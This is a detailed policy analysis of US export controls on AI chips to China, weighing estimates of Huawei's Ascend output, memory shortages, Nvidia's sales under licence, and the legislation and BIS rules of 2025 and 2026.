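Nvidia has the most obvious interest in looser controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described China as a $50 billion opportunity, according to Gordon's *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (2025). From August 2025 the US government had a financial interest too, because Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from China in return for export licences.

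Some supporters of the controls have commercial interests too. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, which would benefit from more chips. Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", and Anthropic answered that national security was bigger than any one company's interest. GeoComply, which co-wrote a paper in favour of location verification, sells location-checking software.

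Some of the analysts also have connections to industry. Kumar has advised chip companies, and one of the three people who wrote CSIS's paper on the limits of the controls is a trade lawyer who specialises in semiconductors. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft give money to Brookings, which says that donors don't influence its findings. All four companies buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, so more sales to China could leave fewer for them. The Asia Society rebuttal criticises "industry-aligned analysts and consultants" who favour loosening the controls, but the only person it names, Paul Triolo, also works with the Asia Society.

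## What Chinese chip supply says about the two arguments

Readers can check both arguments against figures on Chinese chip supply without weighing anyone's motives. The Chinese market should look different if the controls hold China back than if they mainly build up Huawei.

| | If the controls hold China back | If the controls mainly build up Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output | Stays small, and stalls where Huawei can't get tools or parts | Grows fast enough to cover most of what Nvidia can't sell |
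| Nvidia's share of the Chinese market | Falls because Nvidia may not sell | Falls because customers switch, and they stay away when sales reopen |
| Price of smuggled chips | Stays well above the American price | Comes down as Chinese chips fill the gap |
| Chinese laboratories | Go on complaining of shortages | Complain less each year |

Nvidia's share is the least useful of these signs, because a company that may not sell will lose market share whichever side is right.

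### How many chips Huawei makes

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Three months later the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which put production at 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025, four times Kessler's figure.

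Later counts support the higher figure. The market research company IDC recorded about 812,000 Huawei shipments in 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Epoch AI estimates 800,000.

Kessler may have been counting only the chips Huawei could make in China. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described the 200,000 as what Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". Many Ascend chips contained foreign-made logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies from TSMC in breach of the controls. The older Ascend 910B uses one die and the newer 910C uses two. On Patel and colleagues' numbers, everything Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 needed roughly 2 million dies, so the TSMC dies could have covered all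 of it. A total of 800,000 chips is therefore compatible with Chinese factories having made very few.

How many they did make is still in dispute. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, was already producing Ascend dies in large numbers. Chris McGuire, the former official whose comparison of American and Chinese chips FDD Action cited, suspects SMIC produced few or none (McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*). McGuire also cites SemiAnalysis's figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. That is far below Patel and colleagues' figure for 2025, and close to their forecast for 2026 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory.

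| Estimate of Ascend chips | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | none | at most 200,000 | none |
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 | up to 300,000, with Chinese memory only |
| McGuire, central case | none | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | none | 800,000 | 2 million |
| IDC | none | 812,000 | none |
| Epoch AI | none | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Huawei's output is growing quickly, as people who want looser controls say, but its growth up to 2025 depended heavily on Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. The 800,000 chips are therefore partly the result of an enforcement failure, which makes them weaker evidence that the controls created a Chinese industry.

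Huawei also accounts for only about half of Chinese supply. IDC counted 1.65 million cards from all Chinese vendors in 2025, including 265,000 from Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, and about 116,000 each from Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin.

### Factories and memory

Two shortages limit what Huawei can make. The first is in manufacturing capacity. The United States and its allies keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips, according to Epoch AI. SMIC also discards more faulty dies. It takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for TSMC on a similar process, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware.

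The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and supply it with data. A die without enough HBM sits idle much of the time.

Washington announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and gave suppliers until the end of the month to comply. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those weeks, out of 11.4 million in all. Shipments from other suppliers brought China's stockpile to 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out around the end of 2025. They expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to supply about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Huawei's output to fall.

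It seems to have risen instead. Epoch AI breaks down its estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 like this:

- 750,000 with ordinary, slower memory in place of HBM;
- 430,000 with HBM from the old stockpile or smuggled in during 2025;
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM.

Patel and colleagues were therefore nearly right about Chinese HBM but wrong about the total, because Huawei designed a chip, the Ascend 950PR, that could do without that memory. The chip suits processing a user's request, when an AI model does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches. It is less suited to generating the answer, which requires repeatedly fetching the model's parameters from memory.

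The new chips are also weaker. Even the better 950 model, which has HBM, does only about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 2026 output, so Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. In testimony to the Senate, David Feith, a former Trump administration official now at the Hudson Institute, used a lower estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American output (Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*).

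When White House officials approved the H200 for China in December 2025, they reportedly took into account an estimate that Huawei could make "a few million" of its 910C chips in 2026. John Moolenaar disputed this within days in a letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP, pointing out that the chip's main parts came from Taiwan and South Korea. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make well under half a million 910Cs in 2026.

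The memory shortage should ease. Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM, and in an optimistic case 12 to 18 million by 2030. The 2030 figure, a roughly 12- to 18-fold increase in two years, is a rough calculation that assumes Chinese memory plants expand very fast. Even then, Huawei would still be behind Nvidia, but it could supply a large part of the Chinese market.

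### Nvidia's share of the market

Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 95 percent before the controls to about 50 percent in 2025. Many reports put the 2025 share at 55 percent, a figure from IDC, which counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards among about 4 million sold. IDC put AMD's share at 4 percent and Chinese vendors' at 41 percent.

Nvidia's share could have fallen this far without Chinese companies selling more chips. In a market of 100 chips, with 95 from Nvidia and 5 from Chinese makers, a ban that stops 90 of Nvidia's chips cuts its share to half even if Chinese sales stay the same. Chinese companies did sell more, but the evidence for that is the 1.65 million cards, not the fall in Nvidia's share.

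IDC also counts cards regardless of how powerful they are. Epoch AI reports estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024. More than twice as many are unlikely to have arrived in 2025, when H20 sales stopped in April, so IDC's 2.2 million probably includes many weaker cards that never needed a licence.

Huang has since said that Nvidia's share in China "dropped to zero", but that can hardly cover everything Nvidia makes. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a graphics card weak enough to export freely, at a total list price of over $35 billion (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). The orders may not all be delivered, but customers who had settled on Huawei would not place orders this large.

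### What Nvidia sold under the licences

The US allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025 and H200 sales that December. If the controls had been the main obstacle, sales should have recovered.

Some of Nvidia's Chinese customers had H20 licences by August 2025, but the company had sold them nothing in the quarter that ended in July, according to Fortune (2025). Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said H20 sales could bring in as much as $5 billion in the next quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased. Those sales brought in about $50 million, according to VectorShift, a site that summarises earnings calls. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China for the missing orders.

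The $5 billion gives a rough idea of demand without political interference. If an H20 sold for $10,000 to $15,000, that sum would have bought 330,000 to 500,000 chips in three months, or 1.3 to 2 million a year. That is more than the roughly 800,000 chips Huawei made in 2025, but the H20 is a weak chip. McGuire puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's, so 2 million H20s do about as much arithmetic as 330,000 H200s. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, which does arithmetic about as fast as an H200. The 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues counted for 2025 would therefore match about 390,000 of either chip.

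Huawei could therefore already replace the processing power, but not the memory, that China would have got from the H20. This is the strongest support for Sacks's claim that selling such an old chip does America little harm. The same argument doesn't apply to the H200. Huawei plans no chip more powerful than the H200 until the end of 2027, and McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce annually before 2028 or 2029.

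Far fewer than 3 million chips arrived. According to Feith, China had received no H200s as of April 2026. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) reports that Kessler told a congressional hearing in July that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the licences BIS had granted. Several large Chinese internet companies then received about 10,000 chips each. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of sales to China under these licences in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November, Kress said the shipments had stopped but gave no reason.

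Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would buy only 80,000 H200s at $30,000 each. At that price, 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Either the stockpile is smaller than the two people said, or Nvidia has not yet counted most of it as sold.

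### Beijing's own limits

The Chinese government limited these purchases itself. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors where possible. Beijing had used other means in 2025. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and IDC noted that many of the new data centres that local governments were building came with implicit instructions to "buy Chinese".

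In December 2025, McGuire called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win access to better chips. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Washington later offered a much better chip and Beijing held most of those back too. Feith suggests that some officials want to force laboratories to use Huawei's chips, while others are holding out for Blackwell or already get better chips through smuggling and remote access.

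China's requests in the 2025 trade talks also suggest that it cares more about making chips than buying them. According to Patel and colleagues, it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, which Huawei needs to make its own AI chips.

Beijing's limits on chip imports complicate both arguments. They hinder Lutnick's plan to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Supporters of stricter enforcement also can't attribute a shortage of H200s in the second half of 2026 to American controls, because Chinese officials were then holding up chips that Washington had approved.

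### Prices and shortages

By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. They were asking over 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a Blackwell server. Both figures come from one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters, and asking prices can be higher than what buyers pay.

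Prices for Nvidia chips in China rose steeply while Huawei nearly doubled its output, so demand must have grown faster than supply from all sources. If Chinese chips were making up for the restricted American ones, prices should have fallen. The Blackwell price is better evidence for the US controls than the H200 price, because the US still bans Blackwell sales to China, while much of the H200's price rise probably reflects China's own import limits.

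Chinese companies' behaviour also suggests that they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's service went down for nearly 12 hours in March 2026 during a severe shortage of computing power, according to Caixin Global (2026). ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips and has set periodic quotas on its cloud services. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that computing power was the only thing keeping China's top laboratories from catching their American rivals, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). Liang was speaking in private and the transcript leaked two months later, which makes the remark more credible than a public complaint aimed at Washington.

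Companies outside China also complain of chip shortages. In November 2025, Nvidia said cloud companies had sold out of capacity on its chips. A shortage in China is therefore partly caused by the worldwide AI boom, and its size matters more than its existence. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry.

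### Whether developers will use Huawei's chips

Chinese chips can replace American ones only if developers can do their work on them. DeepSeek failed to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips even though Huawei sent engineers to help, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues add that in September 2025 DeepSeek was still running its finished models mostly on Western hardware.

Zhipu's GLM-5 shows that training on Chinese chips is possible. Epoch AI expects it to get easier, since each laboratory that tries exposes faults for Huawei to fix, but finds that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. The officials who set aside H200s for training also seem to think Chinese chips are not yet good enough for it. Half of Huawei's output in 2026 is the 950PR, a chip it designed for running models.

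### What a sale to China adds

Does an American chip sold to China replace a Chinese one, or does China end up with both? Let $s$, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of American chips that take the place of Chinese-made ones, with every chip measured in the same units of computing power. If American companies sell $N$ chips, China's total rises by

$$N \times (1 - s)$$

and Chinese chipmakers lose sales of $N \times s$. For 100,000 chips:

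| $s$ | Added to China's total | Sales lost by Chinese chipmakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 100,000 |

The argument for keeping the chips out depends on $s$ being close to 0, because each sale then makes China stronger without harming Huawei. The argument for selling more depends on $s$ being close to 1, so that sales take customers from Huawei and add little to China's chip supply.

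If the chips are H200s and $s$ is 0.2, the 20,000 lost sales correspond to about 33,000 910Cs, using DeepSeek's 60 percent figure. That is about 4 percent of Huawei's 2025 output, and losing that much would not cripple the company.

Selling could still make sense at a low $s$ if each lost sale did Huawei lasting damage, for instance by leaving it less money for research. For China to end up with no more computing power in the long run, each lost sale would have to prevent $(1 - s)/s$ Chinese chips from being made later. That is four chips at $s = 0.2$ and one at $s = 0.5$. Even then, China could use the American chips in the meantime.

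At present $s$ is probably low, because Chinese factories can't keep up with orders. If Huawei can make 1.5 million chips and customers want 3 million, Huawei will still sell all 1.5 million when some customers buy from Nvidia instead. $s$ would approach 1 only if Huawei could make more chips than customers wanted, because a sale by Nvidia would then leave an Ascend unsold.

Beijing's rationing also keeps $s$ low, because H200s that companies use only for training compete little with Huawei's chips. The 200,000 H200s that Beijing was reportedly ready to approve would provide nearly a quarter as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026.

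An H200 bought under licence might also replace a smuggled chip, or computing time that the buyer would have rented abroad. China's total computing power would then rise by less than the formula gives, though Huawei would lose no sales. If Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is right, this effect could be large.

$s$ may rise over several years. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. Huawei's software should also improve as more people use it. But $s$ rises only if supply catches up with demand, and McGuire expects China's shortage to get worse because each generation of AI models needs much more computing power than the last. Someone could therefore consistently accept the loosening argument for 2030 but reject it for 2026.

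### Whether the controls caused China's drive for self-reliance

Like the Asia Society, Feith argues that Beijing's wish for self-reliance predates the chip controls. He adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls on those goods. This shows that Beijing didn't need export controls to prompt it to subsidise an industry, but the chip controls could still have sped up the growth of China's chip industry.

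CSIS describes China's effort to end its reliance on Western chip technology as a response to the controls. It traces Huawei's role in that effort to 2019, when the first Trump administration cut the company off from American technology. According to Tech Policy Press, Huawei executives have acknowledged American policy's role.

The timing of Huawei's investment supports critics of the export controls. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei bought almost no chipmaking machines in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on them in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. A chipmaking ambition that goes back to 2014 can't by itself explain that jump. The October 2022 controls can, but so can the worldwide rush for AI chips that began within weeks of them. Huawei also had its own reasons to build factories after 2019, and selling Nvidia's H20 chips to Alibaba would not have removed those reasons.

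Even if the controls on finished chips did speed up China's chip development, lifting them now would not necessarily slow it. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Beijing's handling of the H20 and H200 suggests that it will reserve customers for those companies whichever chips Washington allows to be exported.

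The chip controls also send customers to Huawei by keeping Nvidia out, while the controls on chipmaking machinery and memory limit how many of those customers Huawei can serve. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. McGuire cites Huawei's low output as a reason not to sell China the H200, but it is mainly evidence that the controls on machinery and memory work. Washington could keep those controls and still sell finished chips, as UnHerd and James Lewis recommended. While $s$ stays low, though, most of the chips sold would add to China's computing power, and Huawei would still sell everything it could make.

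## What Washington decided in 2025 and on what grounds

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed for that market. The administration let sales resume in July, and in December it approved sales of the much more powerful H200 there. Meanwhile, federal prosecutors charged people with smuggling chips into China, and Congress passed none of the bills to restrict chip sales or track exported chips.

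These decisions covered three separate questions: which chips American companies may sell to China, how hard the government pursues people who send chips there without permission, and whether exported chips must include a way to check their location. The government can allow more sales and still prosecute smugglers, and it can prosecute them without requiring location checks. Most of the decisions on sales followed the loosening reading, which favours selling China more chips. The enforcement reading, which treats leaks as a reason for stricter policing, had some success with prosecutions but did not lead to a requirement for location checks.

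### April: a licence for the H20

On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, to any other country under an American arms embargo, or to any company with its headquarters or parent company in one of those countries. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two. Nvidia had kept the H20's processing power under the legal limit, so the government based the restriction on how fast the chip moves data.

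Officials told Nvidia that the H20 might be "used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". This was the only decision that year about what Nvidia could sell that officials justified partly by the risk of diversion. Their concern went beyond smuggling, because an H20 could enter China lawfully and then be put to a forbidden use. Rules already restricted the use of chips in supercomputers above a certain size. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* thought that Tencent had "very likely" broken those rules by installing H20s in a facility for training a large model. The group suspected that the machine used to train DeepSeek's V3 model broke them too.

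A location check could not have caught such misuse inside China. The government cut off the lawful supply instead. That fits the enforcement reading's premise that the chips are worth withholding, but it did not help find the H100s that dealers were already smuggling. Nvidia (2025) put the charge at $4.5 billion, $1 billion less than it had forecast, in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s.

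### May: the Diffusion Rule and three warnings

On 13 May the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Neither reason concerns sales to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told his enforcement officers not to apply the rule and promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries.

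BIS still had to publish a formal repeal, and it said a replacement rule would follow. Until then, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the controls went back to what they had been in December 2024, with sales open to many countries and strict limits on China. A shell company in Malaysia could therefore still buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day, which Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists:

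- advice to American companies on protecting their supply chains against diversion;
- a warning about letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models;
- a warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascends.

The second warning relied on existing "catch-all" controls and did not set up a new licensing system. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a seller who knows that a customer will use the chips to train AI models may need a licence under these controls or face penalties. The guidance made it harder for sellers to defend themselves by claiming they did not know how the chips would be used.

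The warning about Huawei's Ascend chips shows that the government could also act against Huawei without selling China anything, by making companies nervous about using them. Two months later, Lutnick and Sacks argued for selling China more chips as a way to contain Huawei.

In its May announcement, the administration therefore acted on both readings. It loosened the rules for most of the world and told exporters to watch more carefully for diversion.

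### July: the H20 returns

In July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the government had assured it "that licenses will be granted". The April licence requirement stayed in force, but the government now intended to approve applications. Officials began reviewing applications in late July, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and issued the first licences in early August, according to DW.

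Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two reasons for allowing chip sales to China. The first was to keep Chinese developers on American technology by staying a step ahead of what China could build "so they keep buying our chips" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). The second was a trade deal. He told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets". PC Gamer, which quotes the remark, explains that the deal covered Chinese exports of rare earths, the metals used in such magnets. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, defended the sales as a way to compete abroad and hold back Huawei, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025).

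Lutnick's two reasons are hard to reconcile. A government offers something in a trade deal because the other side wants it, and China would have little reason to want a chip whose main effect was to weaken Huawei. Both reasons can hold only if laboratories in China wanted the chips they were short of while Huawei's backers wanted to keep Nvidia out. Neither reason addressed the government's concern from April that H20s would end up in a supercomputer.

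The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected within days in a letter to Lutnick. It reminded him of his statement at his confirmation hearing that China must not go on "using our tools to compete with us". It also claimed that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei could make. The claim was fair for memory, but Huawei's 910C was already faster at arithmetic.

### July: location checks to "explore"

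On 23 July the administration published its overall plan for AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a passage on enforcing the chip controls, which calls for "creative approaches". It makes two recommendations:

1. The Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council should work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" so that advanced chips do not end up in countries of concern.
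2. Commerce should work with intelligence officials to track where smugglers are diverting chips, then use the results to step up checks on buyers in high-risk countries, especially those where BIS has no export control officer.

This was the closest the executive branch came in 2025 to the Chip Security Act, the bill to require such checks. Representative Bill Foster said the plan "aligns closely" with the bill, and a spokesman for Senator Tom Cotton welcomed the plan, according to TimesLIVE (2025). But the plan only directed three agencies to explore the idea. It set no deadline, required nothing of chipmakers, and did not specify the method or the cost.

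The second recommendation addressed BIS's shortage of officers abroad, but the plan did not attach money or a number of posts to it.

The plan also urges exporting complete American AI systems to allies, on the grounds that those countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals, and it recommends new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. So the administration wanted to sell more chips to friendly countries, check that the chips stayed there, and make it harder for China to produce its own. The policy is coherent, but the plan does not say which American chips China should be able to buy, even though the government had agreed to H20 sales about a week earlier.

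### August: 15 percent

On 11 August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China. Fortune (2025) reports that the arrangement covered the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Jensen Huang had bargained him down. OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025) quotes him as saying he wanted the money "because I'm giving you a release". He called the H20 "obsolete" and said that China already had it in another form.

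The payment had no published legal basis. In a filing later that month, quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia wrote that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent but that the government had issued no regulation requiring it.

The sums turned out to be small. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, and 15 percent of that is about $7.5 million.

A revenue share doesn't fit either reading. If H20s in China are dangerous, the fee doesn't make them less so. If selling them hurts Huawei, the fee weakens the policy, because Nvidia must either charge more or earn less on each chip. The fee also applies only to lawful sales, so it doesn't help the government stop smugglers.

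At the same press conference, Trump said he might allow a version of Nvidia's Blackwell with 30 to 50 percent less performance, according to Capital Brief.

### The GAIN AI Act

The chip measure that went furthest in Congress in 2025 was the GAIN AI Act, written by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would require chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo, and it did not address diversion. The Senate included it in its version of the NDAA, the annual defence bill, which passed by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October (Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025)).

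A right of first refusal for American buyers could have worked as a ban on sales to China, because cloud companies were buying every advanced chip they could get and American orders might never have left any to export. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) described the measure as an effective bar on Nvidia and AMD.

It would not have caught smugglers either, because an order like the one Alan Hao Hsu placed with Lenovo, supposedly for an American user, would have received priority.

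By September, Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act. The administration feared the measure would undermine its strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with its recent deals on sales to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compares the measure to the Diffusion Rule and objects that it would restrict even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. Nvidia argued that the measure was unnecessary because the company would never deprive its American customers of chips.

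Microsoft supported the measure and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025). Amazon also supported it, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. The measure would have given Microsoft and Amazon priority in buying Nvidia's chips.

The House had left the measure out of its own defence bill, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it. Huang visited the Capitol on 3 December, and within days news emerged that the negotiators had dropped the measure. MeriTalk confirmed that the final agreement did not include it.

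The defence bill that became law that month was still tough on Chinese technology. In *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, Kraus (2026) describes a ban on DeepSeek's models across the Defense Department and new limits on American investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors. Kraus calls the administration's approval of chip sales "a notable exception" to this trend.

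### The bill of 4 December

With the GAIN AI Act gone, Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced a simpler bill on 4 December with two more senators from each party, including Cotton. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025), would require a licence for any advanced data-centre chip going to China or another adversary, or to a company based there, and would order the commerce secretary to "deny any application for such a license".

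The bill set its limits just above what Washington already allowed, so it would have blocked chips better than the H20 but not the H20 itself. The limits would have been fixed for 30 months. After that, Commerce could have raised them only if a majority of the committee that reviews export restrictions on foreign buyers approved, and only after explaining to Congress how the resulting sales would affect China's leading AI companies and its military.

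Cotton said the bill would "codify current administration policy". It was meant to stop the administration from changing that policy, but the administration changed it four days later.

*Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025), which announced the bill, stated that China can't make enough good chips and relies "on smuggling or legal exports". The bill dealt only with legal exports. It gave BIS no new officers and required no location check, so the senators used smuggling as evidence of how badly China wanted American chips and left the task of stopping it to other legislation.

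Several other chip bills were pending in Congress. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB3374* (2025) lists the Chip Security Act, the No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act among related measures. On 18 December House Democrats introduced the RESTRICT Act, another bill to prohibit sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern. It had fifteen Democratic co-sponsors and no Republican ones, according to AIP's *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies (RESTRICT) Act* (2025).

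### 8 December: one chip, two announcements

In *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post*, Trump (2025) announced on 8 December that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China. He said that he had already told President Xi, that the United States would receive 25 percent, and that the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. He also attacked the Biden administration for making companies spend billions on "degraded" chips for China "that nobody wanted". Trump himself had reopened sales of one such chip, the H20, that summer.

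The deal excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, and the same approach would apply to AMD and Intel, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. Nvidia said that letting the Commerce Department vet buyers would "strike a thoughtful balance" (PBS).

A few days later, Sacks said the United States was selling "not the best but lagging chips" to take market share from Huawei, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. The same article reports that the administration justified the sale partly by the H200's 18-month lag behind Nvidia's latest chips. That justification compares the H200 with what Americans could buy, whereas the view that the decision loosened controls rests on comparing it with what Huawei could make, and Huawei had no chip as good.

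The same day, prosecutors in Texas announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case about smuggling H100s and H200s to China. The local U.S. attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called the chips "integral to modern military applications" and warned that the country that controlled them "will control AI technology" (Department of Justice). According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas' *Operation Gatekeeper* (2025), the press conference included the special agent in charge of the Dallas enforcement office of BIS, the agency that would soon write the rule for selling H200s lawfully.

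The two announcements were legally consistent, because an exporter still needed a licence for the H200 and the defendants allegedly shipped theirs without one. The reasons behind the announcements are harder to reconcile. If Ganjei was right about what the chips can do, an H200 sold with a licence and a 25 percent fee would be just as useful to China's armed forces as a smuggled one. The government would have to rely on conditions to keep lawfully sold H200s away from military users.

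### The rule of January 2026

BIS set out those conditions on 15 January 2026, in the rule that moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. The rule covers chips below 21,000 on BIS's scale of processing performance and below 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The senators' bill, the SAFE Chips Act, would have set those limits at 4,800 and 4,100, so the rule's limit on processing performance is more than four times as high.

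Several of the details matter for diversion:

- **Route.** Only exports from the United States get the milder treatment. An H200 already in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial if someone wants to send it on to China.
- **Chinese companies abroad.** Alibaba could hope for a licence to use H200s in China but should expect a refusal for its data centres in Malaysia.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must check samples from the shipments in the United States to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.
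- **Users.** The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military use, describe the buyer's physical security, and list any customers in China and seven other countries who will use the chips remotely.

The volume cap is looser than it first appears because it counts past years' sales. An exporter may send China up to half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers since that product first went on sale. A company that had shipped a million H200s for use in the United States could send 500,000 to China.

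Requiring the chips to pass through the United States for testing also allowed the government to tax them on the way. According to DW, the White House planned to collect the 25 percent as an import tax when the chips arrived from Taiwan. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that tariffs rose in parallel on chips with the same performance thresholds, and JD Supra treats the rule as carrying out Trump's December announcement.

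The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the word "divert" in the rule only about factories. Exporters must show that making chips for China will not divert production capacity from American customers. The conditions on users do address misuse inside China, but they depend heavily on paperwork from exporters and buyers, which smugglers had already shown they could easily falsify. BIS promised to check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate" but did not specify them. The laboratory test establishes what a chip is before it leaves the country, but the rule does not require the chip to report its location afterwards.

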